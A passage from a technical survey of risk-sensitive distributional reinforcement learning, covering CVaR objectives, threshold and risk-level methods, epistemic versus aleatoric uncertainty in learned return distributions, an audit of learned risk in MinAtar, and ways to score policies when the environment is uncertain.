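Such a reward also identifies the best policy but may misrank the others. At level 0.455, Steady (always 5) has a CVaR of 5, Mixed (9 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0) has 5.04, and Gamble (12 with probability 0.9, otherwise −20) has 4.97, so Mixed ranks first and Gamble last. Mixed's best threshold is 9, and the expected shortfalls below it are 4 for Steady, 1.8 for Mixed and 2.9 for Gamble. The reward based on that threshold favors smaller shortfalls, so it correctly ranks Mixed first but puts Gamble ahead of Steady. An engineer who wants the full ranking still needs the distributions, or a separate threshold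 for each policy.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the conversion is possible only if the objective is an expected utility and is indifferent to $\gamma$. Their example of an objective that is not an expected utility gives a policy a score of 1 if its total has no chance of ending below zero, and 0 otherwise. If a policy ends at −1 with probability $p$ and at 0 otherwise, an expected utility changes in proportion to $p$, whereas this score drops to 0 for any $p$ above zero. Distributional value iteration can still optimise this objective when runs have a fixed length and no discounting, because the objective is indifferent to mixtures.

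The difference matters less in practice than it sounds, because an ordinary agent could maximise the probability of ending at zero or above. If any policy is completely safe, that agent will find one, and if none is, all policies tie under the strict objective anyway. But the reward cannot reproduce the strict objective's ranking, because it ranks a policy with a 1% chance of a negative total above one with a 50% chance, while the strict objective ranks them equally.

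### Other ways to use the stock

Learning a separate distribution for every stock takes a lot of data. Lim and Malik's algorithm avoids most of this by storing one return distribution per state and action, as QR-DQN does, and using past rewards only to choose actions. The agent starts with the action whose CVaR is best and takes that action's $\alpha$-quantile as its threshold $s$. After each reward $r$, it updates the threshold to $(s - r)/\gamma$, then picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it. The algorithm chooses the next action in its learning targets the same way.

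A single distribution per state cannot represent the future return of an agent that will act differently after good and bad luck, because that return depends on the stock. Lim and Malik's guarantee therefore covers only problems whose best policy is unique and depends only on the state, such as the two-state problem. For these, they prove only that the right distributions can be a fixed point of the update, under a further condition on the thresholds, and leave open whether learning converges to them. Learning did converge in their small tests, sometimes even to policies that reacted to past reward. In their Asterix experiment, their agent had a better CVaR overall than both the risk-greedy agent and the one that maximised the average.

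Moghimi and Ku extend the threshold method to spectral risk measures. They replace the single threshold with a concave utility function made of straight pieces that meet at each learned quantile of the run's return. Their agent alternates between improving its policy for the current utility function and recalculating the function from the new return distribution. They prove that the score never falls from one round to the next, but this does not guarantee the best policy. The alternating search in the two-state problem never gets worse either, and it still stops at 0.05.

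In a simulated trading task, Moghimi and Ku's method reached about the same CVaR at level 0.2 as an agent that applied CVaR at every step, but had a higher average return. The two agents also used different learning algorithms. In a cleaner comparison, Moghimi and Ku changed only how the agent applied an exponential spectral measure. Applying it at every step, rather than to the whole run, made the policy more conservative and lowered the average return. In this task, whole-run optimisation helped more by avoiding needless caution than by improving the worst runs.

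*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) removes the condition of indifference to $\gamma$ for runs of fixed length. The agent also keeps track of time, so it can convert every result back to the scale at the start before scoring it. This allows entropic risk and mean-variance criteria, and other kinds of discounting such as hyperbolic discounting, where a reward after $t$ steps has weight $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and slowly later.

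An example with six prizes at increasing distances illustrates how time and risk interact. The nearest pays 40 or 0 with equal probability, the fourth always pays 20, and the furthest pays 40 or 30. With ordinary discounting at $\gamma = 0.8$, a strongly cautious agent picks the sure 20. With hyperbolic discounting, it goes on to the furthest prize, while a risk-neutral agent switches to the nearest one. Each of the six combinations of three attitudes to risk and two kinds of discounting leads to a different choice.

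### Why keeping track of the risk level fails

Another approach is to record a changing risk level instead of the stock. This looks attractive because a level always lies between 0 and 1. It rests on a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_\xi \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(Z \mid s')$$

An imaginary opponent multiplies the probability $p(s')$ of each next state $s'$ by a factor $\xi(s')$ of at most $1/\alpha$, chosen so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The level in state $s'$ then becomes $\alpha\xi(s')$. In the two-state problem, the opponent puts all the probability on the second state, which raises the level there from 0.2 to 2/3. At that level, A1 correctly ranks above A2.

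In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that stores the CVaR level in the state and takes the best action for each level. Many later methods built on it. In 2023 Hau, Delage, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik gave examples in which it returns a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand then investigated why and showed that the algorithm can overestimate a policy's true CVaR but never underestimates it.

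For example, suppose the agent is sent left or right at random, with equal probability. On the right it receives 8. On the left it chooses between a sure 4 and a fair toss for 0 or 12. At level 0.75, both choices give the whole run a CVaR of 5.33, as does any random mixture of the two, but the algorithm calculates a value of 6. An agent using that value would turn down a sure 5.5 offered in place of the run.

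The error arises because the algorithm lets the agent choose its action after the opponent has set the level. The opponent's best plan is to raise the level on the left to 1 against the sure 4, but to lower it to 0.5 against the toss, so that only the zeros count. The agent answers a level of 1 with the toss and a level of 0.5 with the sure 4, so the opponent can do no better than 0.75 on both sides. In a real run no opponent announces a level, so the agent must choose one action for the left-hand state. The stock avoids this problem because it records rewards that the agent has actually received.

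Godbout and Durand also prove that in some environments no single policy based on risk levels is optimal for every starting level. They recommend training a policy for the level the user cares about.

*Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) shows that risk levels do work for value-at-risk. Here the level is the share of runs the agent may let fall below its target. The agent itself divides this allowance among the next states, so the division and the choice of actions serve the same aim. Hau and colleagues turn this into a Q-learning algorithm that does not need the transition probabilities, and prove that it converges.

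### Risk-neutral below the threshold, indifferent above it

An agent that minimises expected shortfall can behave in ways that few people would call cautious. If every possible outcome lies below the threshold, the shortfall is the threshold minus the return, so the agent maximises the average return. In the example with a threshold of 12, an agent that has received 0 would choose a fair toss between −7 and 11.5 over a sure 2, because the toss averages 2.25. The agent is indifferent between actions when all their outcomes lie above the threshold, since they all have zero shortfall. With a surplus of 10, for example, it is indifferent between losing 5 and gaining 5.

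Good luck can therefore make the agent either more or less careful. Moghimi and Ku write that an agent optimising a whole-run measure grows more cautious after favourable events, while Lim and Malik write that it can take riskier actions once it has collected enough reward. After a first reward of 10, the agent with a threshold of 12 is cautious and takes the sure 2. After a first reward of 20, it would be indifferent between the sure 2 and the toss.

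The effect of such ties appears in a grid experiment by Ávila Pires and colleagues, in which the agent tried to improve its best outcomes instead of its worst. Three cells in a row each paid 1.5 or nothing, and the agent's threshold was so high that only three successes could beat it. After one failure, every action scored the same and the agent moved at random. About 3% of runs ended with a return of 0, which matches the 1 in 32 expected from random movement, even though the agent could always have left the row to collect a guaranteed reward.

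In one sense the agent is only doing what the user asked. CVaR is the average of the worst outcomes, so it is risk-neutral within the tail and ignores everything above it. If the level is 0.1, a policy that turns a bad run into a gamble with a better average improves the worst tenth of runs. A user who finds this unacceptable has a reason to choose a different measure, because a better algorithm for CVaR won't help.

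Spectral measures are the most direct alternative. A measure that gives weight 0.2 to the mean and 0.8 to CVaR at level 0.1 corresponds to a utility function with a slope of 0.2 above the threshold and 8.2 below it. The agent is therefore no longer indifferent to gains above the threshold. But the function is still linear below the threshold, so an agent that has fallen far behind remains risk-neutral. Keeping the agent cautious there requires another bend further down. An equal mixture of CVaR at levels 0.1 and 0.5, for example, has a slope of 6 below the 0.1-quantile, 1 between the two quantiles and 0 above the median. With this mixture, an agent in the lower half of outcomes still has a reason to avoid the lowest tenth.

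A simpler repair is to break ties by average return. If several actions truly have no shortfall, choosing the one with the highest average does not lower CVaR. But true ties are hard to recognise when the predictions are learned. When DηN wrongly predicted no shortfall for any action, this rule would probably have stopped it from wandering, but might have sent it to the risky exit, which had the higher average. The rule also does not help an agent below the threshold.

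Smooth utility functions avoid exact ties, but Moghimi and colleagues prove that, with discounting, an agent with a smooth and strictly increasing utility becomes risk-neutral as the run goes on. The remaining rewards, discounted back to the start of the run, become so small that the utility curve is almost straight over their range. For entropic risk, Moghimi and colleagues also bound the loss from switching to a risk-neutral policy after $T$ steps. With $\beta = -0.1$ in the notation used here, rewards that vary by at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, switching after 20 steps reduces the whole-run objective by at most 0.02. This loss is small, but the late risk-neutrality may still alarm somebody watching the run at that point.

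Dynamic risk answers the objection more fully because it applies the same caution at every step, regardless of past reward. An operator who takes over halfway through a run may well prefer it, but the agent no longer optimises its return in the worst runs as judged from the start.

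## What a learned return distribution does not know

Static and dynamic risk measures both need a return distribution, which an agent has to learn from limited experience. A user who chooses the right measure and an algorithm that optimises it can still rank policies badly if that experience lacked something important, and the return distribution does not represent this kind of ignorance.

### The return distribution and the value distribution

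Suppose the delivery robot does not know the probability $p$ that the bridge jams. Crossing returns −1 with probability $p$ and 8 otherwise. This return distribution has an average of $8 - 9p$. Because the robot is unsure about $p$, it is also unsure about this average. Its beliefs about the average form the value distribution.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the two formally. Let $v^{\pi,p}(s)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ when the environment has transition probabilities $p$. The agent does not know these probabilities, so Luis and colleagues replace them with a random quantity $P$, which follows the agent's beliefs after it has seen its data:

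$$V^\pi(s) = v^{\pi,P}(s)$$

To sample $V^\pi(s)$, the agent draws a possible environment from its beliefs and computes the policy's average return there. Averaging removes the randomness of individual runs, so the remaining spread comes only from uncertainty about which environment is real.

More data affects the two distributions differently. Suppose the robot starts by treating every jam probability as equally likely, and then meets a jam on three crossings in ten:

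| Crossings | Jams | Standard deviation of the value distribution | Standard deviation of the return distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.18 | 4.12 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.13 | 4.12 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 0.013 | 4.12 |

With unlimited data, the value distribution shrinks to a single point at 5.3, but the return distribution stays spread out because the robot will still sometimes encounter a jam even when the jam probability is known exactly.

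Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, add that the value distribution narrows only on average, and a surprising outcome can widen it. Its standard deviation is 0.69 after ten clear crossings, and a jam on the eleventh raises it to 0.87.

The fair coin and the trick coin are the two extremes. For 100 tosses, the fair coin's value distribution is a single point at 500, and all the spread is in its return distribution. The trick coin's return is certain once somebody knows which face it shows, so all the spread is in its value distribution.

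### A hazard that never appeared

Suppose a policy called Bold loses 100 in 1% of runs and returns 10 in the rest, while a policy called Careful always returns 8. Bold has the higher mean, 8.9, but its CVaR at level 0.05 is

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-100) + 0.04 \times 10}{0.05} = -12$$

A user who cares about the worst twentieth of runs should therefore choose Careful.

An engineer trains a distributional learner on 50 independent runs of each policy. The probability that none of Bold's runs contains the loss is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. In that case, the learned distribution gives Bold a certain return of 10, so its CVaR is 10 at every level and Bold ranks first. A more cautious risk measure would still rank Bold first, because a certain 10 dominates a certain 8.

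More runs would reduce this sampling error, but the engineer cannot tell from the learned distribution that she needs them. It gives a return of 10 probability 1 after 50 clean runs and would do the same after 50,000. If the loss had a probability above 5.8%, 50 clean runs would occur less than one time in twenty, so by the usual 95% standard any probability up to 5.8% remains plausible. At 5.8%, the CVaR at level 0.05 is −100. After 50,000 clean runs, the highest plausible probability is about 0.006%, which gives a CVaR of 9.87.

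Even this calculation requires knowing that a loss of 100 is possible, and the 50 runs contain no evidence of one. Algorithms based on the distributional Bellman equation have the same problem, because joining steps from different runs cannot produce a loss that no recorded step leads to.

### Osband's lemma

Some exploration methods need an estimate of how unsure the agent is. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that using the return distribution for this can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions.

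The example uses Thompson sampling, an exploration method in which the agent draws one plausible average reward for each action from its beliefs, then takes the action with the highest draw. As its beliefs narrow, it stops choosing poor actions.

The agent chooses repeatedly between two actions and already knows both reward distributions exactly. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Action 2 always gives $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 0.5. The agent is certain that the mean rewards are 0.5 and $1 - \varepsilon$, so correct Thompson sampling draws exactly these values and takes action 2 every time.

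Now suppose the agent draws from the return distributions instead. Half the time, the draw for action 1 is 1, which beats $1 - \varepsilon$. The agent therefore takes action 1 on half of its turns and gives up $(1 - \varepsilon) - 0.5$ on average each time. Over $T$ turns, the expected loss is

$$\frac12\left(\frac12 - \varepsilon\right)T$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent earns 0.7 per turn when it could earn 0.9. It never improves, because it has nothing left to learn and the misleading spread is permanent.

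*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure in a simulation with ten actions. The reward's standard deviation was 1 for the best action and 5 for the others. An agent that added a bonus for the spread of the learned distribution kept preferring the noisy actions. Multiplying the bonus by $\sqrt{\log t / t}$, which shrinks as the number of turns $t$ grows, gave much better results. This factor follows a general rule for how fast uncertainty falls. It does not measure how much the agent knows about a particular action, so a state first reached late in training gets almost no bonus.

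Osband and colleagues also warn that an agent's uncertainty about average returns can be just as poor a substitute for the return distribution. This converse mistake matters more for ranking by risk. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 4.9 and a coin toss for 0 or 10, and knows the coin is fair. It is certain of both averages, so its value distributions are single points at 4.9 and 5. Any risk measure applied to them ranks the toss first, although half of its runs return 0. As an agent learns more, ranking by the tail of the value distribution becomes closer to ranking by mean.

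The lemma rules out using the learned distribution as a set of beliefs. It is not a criticism of how C51 or QR-DQN choose actions, since neither uses its distribution that way.

### How ignorance gets into learned quantiles

The true return distribution reflects only chance, but a trained network's estimate of it also depends on how training started and how far it got. Mavrin and colleagues illustrate this with a return that is always the same. The learner's quantiles start spread out, and any spread that remains during training is error. When the return is random, the learned spread combines chance and error, and the two are hard to separate.

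With quantile regression, the error left over from the initial estimates is worst in the tails. Suppose the return is always 5, the estimate at level 0.05 starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. Every target lies above the estimate, so each update raises it by only $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$, and reaching 5 takes 1,000 updates. After 200 updates the estimate is still 1, so an action with no risk appears to have a bad tail.

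All states share the same weights in a deep network, so an update for a common state also changes the predictions for rare ones. In a state that the agent has hardly visited, the predicted quantiles depend mostly on the initial weights and on how the network generalises from other states, so the predicted distribution can be too wide or too narrow. For example, if the network generalises from dry bridges to an icy one, it will predict the narrow distribution of a dry bridge.

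With enough data in a well-behaved setting, the variance of the learned distribution approaches the aleatoric uncertainty. But *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* notes that distributional reinforcement learning alone has no natural way to separate the aleatoric and epistemic parts of a learned spread.

### Why one set of quantiles overstates chance

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the mixture affects a variance estimate. Let $y_i(\theta)$ be the return that a network with parameters $\theta$ predicts for quantile $i$. Many values of $\theta$ are compatible with the data, some more plausible than others. Clements and colleagues define

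$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_\theta\,(y_i(\theta))\bigr], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta\,[y_i(\theta)]\bigr)$$

Epistemic uncertainty is the variance of each quantile across plausible networks, averaged over the quantiles. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance across quantiles after each quantile has been averaged over the networks. The two add up to the total variance.

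In practice, most people train one network and take the variance of its quantiles. Write $\bar y(\theta)$ for the average of one network's quantiles. The expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_i\,(y_i(\theta))\bigr] = \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} + \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_\theta\,(y_i(\theta) - \bar y(\theta))\bigr]$$

The last term is a variance, so it cannot be negative, and it biases the estimate upwards. Each quantile has its own error, and these errors push the quantiles apart. The estimated variance includes this extra spread as if it were randomness in the return.

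For example, suppose two equally plausible networks each predict two quantiles, one predicting 3 and 7 and the other 5 and 5. The averaged quantiles are 4 and 6, so the aleatoric variance is 1. The individual networks give variances of 4 and 0, an average of 2.

The bias disappears if the agent's uncertainty shifts all the quantiles by the same amount. If one network predicts quantiles of 4 and 6 and the other predicts 6 and 8, each has a variance of 1, which is correct. But the networks disagree about whether the average return is 5 or 7, and neither variance reflects this. In general, a single network's variance leaves out the variance of $\bar y(\theta)$, the spread of the value distribution, so it misses the agent's uncertainty about the average return even when it overstates the randomness of returns.

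The definition compares one network with the average of all plausible networks, not with the real environment, so it doesn't imply that learned tails are always too pessimistic. If every plausible network was trained on the same 50 clean runs, they may all predict that Bold is safe.

Clements and colleagues tested the effect of this bias in a small grid world with two routes to a goal. The route along a cliff returned 4.8 on average, but wind blew the agent off the edge with probability 0.05. The safe route always returned 4. Two cautious agents learned to take the safe route. One used the variance of a single set of quantiles, and the other compared two networks to correct the bias. The first took longer to find the safe route and fell more often during training. The results were averaged over 30 training seeds. They show that the bias can matter, but the task was too small to show how much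 it matters elsewhere.

### Hidden causes that look like chance

Suppose the bridge always jams at rush hour, and only then, and three trips in ten fall in rush hour. A robot without a clock learns that the bridge returns −1 with probability 0.3 and 8 otherwise. This prediction is accurate, and more trips of the same kind won't narrow it. But a robot with a clock would face no uncertainty. It would take the ring road at rush hour, for a return of 4.4, and the bridge at other times, for a return of 8. This raises the average from 5.3 to 6.92 and the worst case from −1 to 4.4.

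What looks like chance therefore depends on what the agent can observe. This also affects rankings, because the learned distribution stays valid only while the hidden causes occur in the same proportions. For example, if the operator later uses the robot only at rush hour, the bridge returns −1 on every run.

Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty*, extend distributional methods to problems in which the agent cannot see the full state. They treat uncertainty about the current state separately from variation in outcomes, and learn a return distribution for each conditional plan, which specifies what to do after each possible observation. They prove that their versions of the distributional Bellman update converge in a form of the Wasserstein distance. This kind of planning still needs a list of possible hidden states, so it cannot account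 for one the designer never thought of, such as rush hour.

### An audit of learned risk

Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, measured how much of the spread in trained networks corresponds to anything in the environment. The audit covered 33 training runs of QR-DQN, C51 and IQN on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In each state, it compared the two actions with the highest predicted means, using

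$$\Delta(s) = W_1\bigl(Z(s,a_1), Z(s,a_2)\bigr) - \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Z(s,a_1)] - \mathbb{E}[Z(s,a_2)]\,\bigr|$$

This gap is zero exactly when one action's return distribution first-order stochastically dominates the other's. If one action returns 5 for certain and the other returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, the gap is $5 - 0 = 5$. A positive gap means that the network predicts a trade-off, so a cautious user and an ordinary one might choose differently.

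Prasad then restarted the game from saved copies of the state, 2,000 times for each action, and compared the actual returns with the predictions. Among the top 2% of states by predicted gap, the restarts contradicted between 40% and 95% of the trade-offs, depending on the game and the algorithm. They confirmed none in the 1,617 states tested in the main audit, and the correlation between predicted and actual gaps was close to zero.

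The clearest failures came from Breakout, in states where the agent had already missed the ball. All 2,000 futures gave the same return, but the network predicted two different, overlapping distributions. Hidden state does not explain the failures, because they were just as common where the observation largely determined the outcome.

The false trade-offs also differed between training runs. When Prasad showed the same state to networks trained with other random seeds, they typically reproduced only about 4% of the predicted gap, although real chance in the game would be the same for all of them. The false trade-offs were fully present after 500,000 training steps and remained after 3 million, by which time the Breakout scores had nearly doubled. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulates, so this spread is not a usable measure of it either.

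The audit also tested whether the predictions lead to safer choices. In the highest-ranked states where one action clearly had the better true CVaR at level 0.1, Prasad counted how often each rule chose it:

| Game | QR-DQN, by learned CVaR | QR-DQN, by mean | C51, by learned CVaR | C51, by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% | 44% | 65% | 71% |
| Seaquest | 34% | 63% | 28% | 56% |
| Asterix | 52% | 48% | 36% | 57% |

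Each figure is based on only 14 to 35 states. Still, the learned CVaR helped QR-DQN greatly in Breakout but did worse than chance in Seaquest, and Prasad found nothing in the predictions that a user could use to anticipate which would happen. Training the agent to choose by CVaR did not make its predicted trade-offs more accurate.

The audit's results may not generalise far. The games seem to contain almost no real trade-offs between the two leading actions, so the audit mainly shows that networks predict trade-offs that do not exist. It provides little evidence on whether they would miss real ones. Choosing the states with the largest predicted gaps also selects for the largest errors. An agent that picks every action by a risk measure faces this problem throughout a run, but it matters much less to an engineer who compares three finished policies from the start of a run.

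Prasad also ran a control in which the right answers were known. In a corridor of ten steps, the agent could take a sure 0.5 or a gamble with the same mean, and its observation showed the size of every gamble. The audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs, and choosing by QR-DQN's learned CVaR gave the safer action at least 99% of the time. The algorithm can therefore learn risk that is visible and close at hand. Prasad had no such control for faint risks that are hard to separate from the environment's dynamics, so how well QR-DQN learns those remains open.

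Such a test is valid only if the random numbers differ between restarts. In Prasad's first attempt, each saved copy of the game included its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future and all predicted risk appeared false. A second attempt used too few restarts and a fixed threshold, so noise alone made two thirds of the trade-offs appear confirmed.

### When the reward may be wrong

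A return distribution is learned with the reward function taken as given. Suppose the robot's designer recorded a late parcel as a reward of 0, but there is a 20% chance that the parcels contain medicine and a late one should have a reward of −20. The recorded return of a jammed crossing is −1. If the parcels are medicine, the true return is $-1 + 0.9 \times (-20) = -19$, and the bridge's mean falls from 5.3 to −0.1. Averaged over both possibilities, the bridge's mean is 4.22, less than the ring road's 4.4, so the doubt reverses even the ranking by mean. More crossings cannot resolve the doubt, because every run yields the recorded reward.

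GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, represent this doubt directly, with a probability distribution $\rho$ over reward functions. They distinguish it from the randomness that distributional reinforcement learning describes, which concerns the outcomes under one reward function. Their method draws $n$ answers $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ from the policy and maximises

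$$\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n}\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\Bigl[\max_{i} R(Y_i)\Bigr]$$

Under each possible reward function, only the best answer counts. The policy therefore does well by covering several possibilities.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems with eight judges, each of which rewarded a particular answer. Depending on the run, only six, three or one of the judges rewarded the correct answer, and the model was not told which. The method handled the wrong judges better than ordinary training on the average reward. It also beat two pessimistic methods, one of which used the lowest of the eight rewards.

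This is good evidence that tracking uncertainty about the reward can help, but the objective is optimistic rather than cautious. Suppose answer A is right with probability 80% and answer B with probability 20%. With two draws, the best policy gives A 80% of the time, and the chance that at least one draw is right is 84%, compared with 80% for always giving A. With only one draw, the mixed policy is right 68% of the time, compared with 80% for always giving A. The delivery robot makes each crossing once, so it would need a different objective.

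### What the method claims to measure

The return distribution describes how much runs will vary, given the policy, environment and reward, which the value distribution cannot do. It is a mistake to read that variation as a measure of what the agent doesn't know, but it would be unfair to call these omissions a failure of distributional reinforcement learning. Bellemare and colleagues said when they introduced C51 that they were not measuring ignorance. Osband and colleagues object to confusing the two kinds of distribution, but accept that an agent can use both.

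Methods that learn only the average return don't measure uncertainty from limited data either, and they would also miss the loss after 50 runs of Bold without one. But the omission matters more when ranking by the tail. It raises the estimated mean from 8.9 to 10, an error of 1.1, and the estimated CVaR at level 0.05 from −12 to 10, an error of 22.

The defence also covers only the return distribution as defined, while users have only an estimate of it. Cheng and colleagues point out that the sampling variability of learned quantiles is still poorly understood. Prasad argues that people already treat the estimates as accurate, for instance when explaining an agent's behaviour, choosing actions by CVaR or monitoring safety, and that this use needs testing whatever the inventors intended. An engineer who reports that Bold has a CVaR of 10 should at least add that the figure comes from 50 runs,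 and list the hazards that could not have appeared in those runs.

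## Ranking policies when the environment itself is uncertain

A ranking can account for some of the uncertainty about the environment if the agent holds beliefs over several possible environments. Each policy then has a return distribution for each environment. The spread within one environment is aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between environments are epistemic uncertainty. A user who wants a single score for each policy has to decide how to combine the two kinds of uncertainty.

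### Four scores

Suppose the environment is believed to be ordinary with probability 0.9 and hostile with probability 0.1. Policy A always returns 10 in the ordinary environment and −10 in the hostile one. Policy B returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1 on each run, in either environment. Policy C always returns 10 in the ordinary environment and behaves like B in the hostile one, so its overall probability of returning −10 is 0.01.

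Let $P$ be an environment drawn from the agent's beliefs and $Z_P$ the policy's return there. Drawing an environment and then running the policy in it gives the pooled return $Z$. A superscript $P$ on CVaR means that it averages over the worst environments instead of the worst runs. At level 0.1, the scores are:

| Score | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled CVaR | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)$ | −10 | −10 | 8 |
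| Average CVaR | $\mathbb{E}_P[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_P)]$ | 8 | −10 | 8 |
| CVaR of means | $\mathrm{CVaR}^P_\alpha(\mathbb{E}[Z_P])$ | −10 | 8 | 8 |
| Nested CVaR | $\mathrm{CVaR}^P_\alpha(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_P))$ | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Pooled CVaR ranks A and B equally because both return −10 with an overall probability of 0.1. Average CVaR ranks A higher because A has no risk within either environment and so scores $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 8$. CVaR of means ranks B higher because B's mean is 8 in both environments, while A's mean is −10 in the worst tenth of environments.

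All of these scores appear in the literature. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) optimises pooled CVaR. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses CVaR of means, which Chen and colleagues had applied to investment strategies in 2018. In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) apply one risk measure within environments and another across them, which gives the nested score when both are CVaR. They prove that the common practice of adding the two kinds of risk is the special case in which the measure across environments is a plain average.

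Rigter and colleagues' analysis of pooled CVaR also explains how the scores are related. In it, the imaginary opponent from the worst-case formula for CVaR can make hostile environments more likely, make bad luck within an environment more likely, or do both. Pooled CVaR is the lowest mean the opponent can produce when these changes together multiply the probability of any run by at most $1/\alpha$, which is 10 at level 0.1. An opponent who can change only the luck produces the average CVaR, and one who can change only the environments produces the CVaR of means, so neither score can be lower than pooled CVaR. Nested CVaR lets the opponent apply the full factor of $1/\alpha$ to the environments and again to the luck, so it can never be higher than pooled CVaR.

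Because of this double allowance, nested CVaR ranks C equal to A and B, although C loses a tenth as often. For the same reason, dynamic CVaR undervalues the lottery that fails only if both stages go badly.

### Which score suits which decision

Pooled CVaR suits a user who will run the policy once. She has a one in ten chance of losing 10 with either A or B, and it doesn't matter to her whether the loss comes from the environment or from bad luck.

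The situation changes if a company must choose one policy for 100 runs in the same environment. With A, the total is either 1,000 or −1,000. With B, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the total averages 800, and even the worst tenth of cases average about 690. CVaR of means therefore ranks B first, though its score of 8 per run for B is slightly too high because 100 runs do not remove luck entirely.

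Average CVaR suits a user who can find out which environment she is in before committing to a policy. If a free test shows that the environment is ordinary, A returns 10 for certain, and if it shows that the environment is hostile, she can decline to run A. The test does not reduce B's risk. Without a test or the freedom to decline, average CVaR hides a one in ten chance that every run of A will fail.

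Nested CVaR makes sense for a manufacturer who sells the same controller to many sites and has promised each one that even its worst runs will be acceptable. The manufacturer needs to know how bad the worst tenth of runs are at the worst tenth of sites. Nested CVaR is too cautious for most other purposes.

If the company can switch policies between its 100 runs, the runs can also serve as tests. It can run A once, keep A if the return is 10, and otherwise use B for the other 99 runs. In the hostile environment, the total then averages $-10 + 99 \times 8 = 782$. The hostile cases are exactly the worst tenth, so the pooled CVaR of the whole plan is 782. This is higher than the pooled CVaR of always using A or always using B, which is about 690 for B.

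Finding such plans requires an agent that updates its beliefs as it learns, so Rigter and colleagues include the history so far in the state. Their example is an automated taxi service that starts each day without knowing the traffic conditions. It gradually learns which roads are busy, but traffic lights and pedestrians remain unpredictable. They treat planning as a game against the imaginary opponent and search that game with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines the most promising sequences of moves in most detail. Their method clearly beat the baselines on two tasks. However, the agent's choice can depend on how much of the allowance the opponent has left, as in the 2015 algorithm by Chow and colleagues, so the method probably shares that algorithm's tendency to overestimate CVaR.

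### Estimating the pieces

The usual way to represent beliefs over environments is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different starting weights and often on different resamples of the data. If each network is a distributional critic with its own quantiles, all four scores can be calculated from the same ensemble. Pooled CVaR combines the quantiles from all the critics and averages the lowest fraction $\alpha$. CVaR of means first averages each critic's quantiles, then averages the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of those means. With ten critics and $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst tenth is a single network, so CVaR of means and nested CVaR both depend heavily on how that network happened to train.

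Eriksson and colleagues use such an ensemble and report that it estimates return distributions better and performs better on risk-sensitive tasks than earlier methods.

Clements and colleagues need only two networks to separate the variances. Their definition requires averages over all plausible networks, but they prove that two independently drawn networks, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, give unbiased estimates:

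$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_i\bigl[(y_i(\theta_A) - y_i(\theta_B))^2\bigr], \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i\bigl(y_i(\theta_A),\, y_i(\theta_B)\bigr)$$

Here $y_i$ is the prediction for quantile $i$. If one network predicts quantiles of 2 and 6 and the other predicts 4 and 8, the epistemic variance is 2 and the aleatoric variance is 4. The covariance estimates aleatoric variance because independent errors in the two networks cancel on average, leaving only the spread they share.

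The agent lowers an action's score in proportion to the aleatoric standard deviation, then adds random noise in proportion to the epistemic standard deviation. It therefore tends to avoid actions with highly variable outcomes and explore actions whose value it is uncertain about. Without the aleatoric penalty, it scored clearly better than QR-DQN on the simplified Atari games of MinAtar. At the end of training, it was still exploring with 10% to 20% of its actions.

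The epistemic estimate has a serious weakness for ranking policies. Both networks learn from the same targets, supplied by a third network, so their disagreement reflects uncertainty about the next step and not about the whole return. If the uncertain part of the environment is ten steps away, the two networks may agree completely. The method also gives variances, so a user must assume a shape for the distribution to calculate CVaR.

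### Learning the value distribution

CVaR of means requires the value distribution, the agent's beliefs about a policy's average return. Luis and colleagues learn this distribution with a Bellman equation of its own:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}\Bigl[\, r(s,A) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,A)\, V^\pi(s') \Bigr]$$

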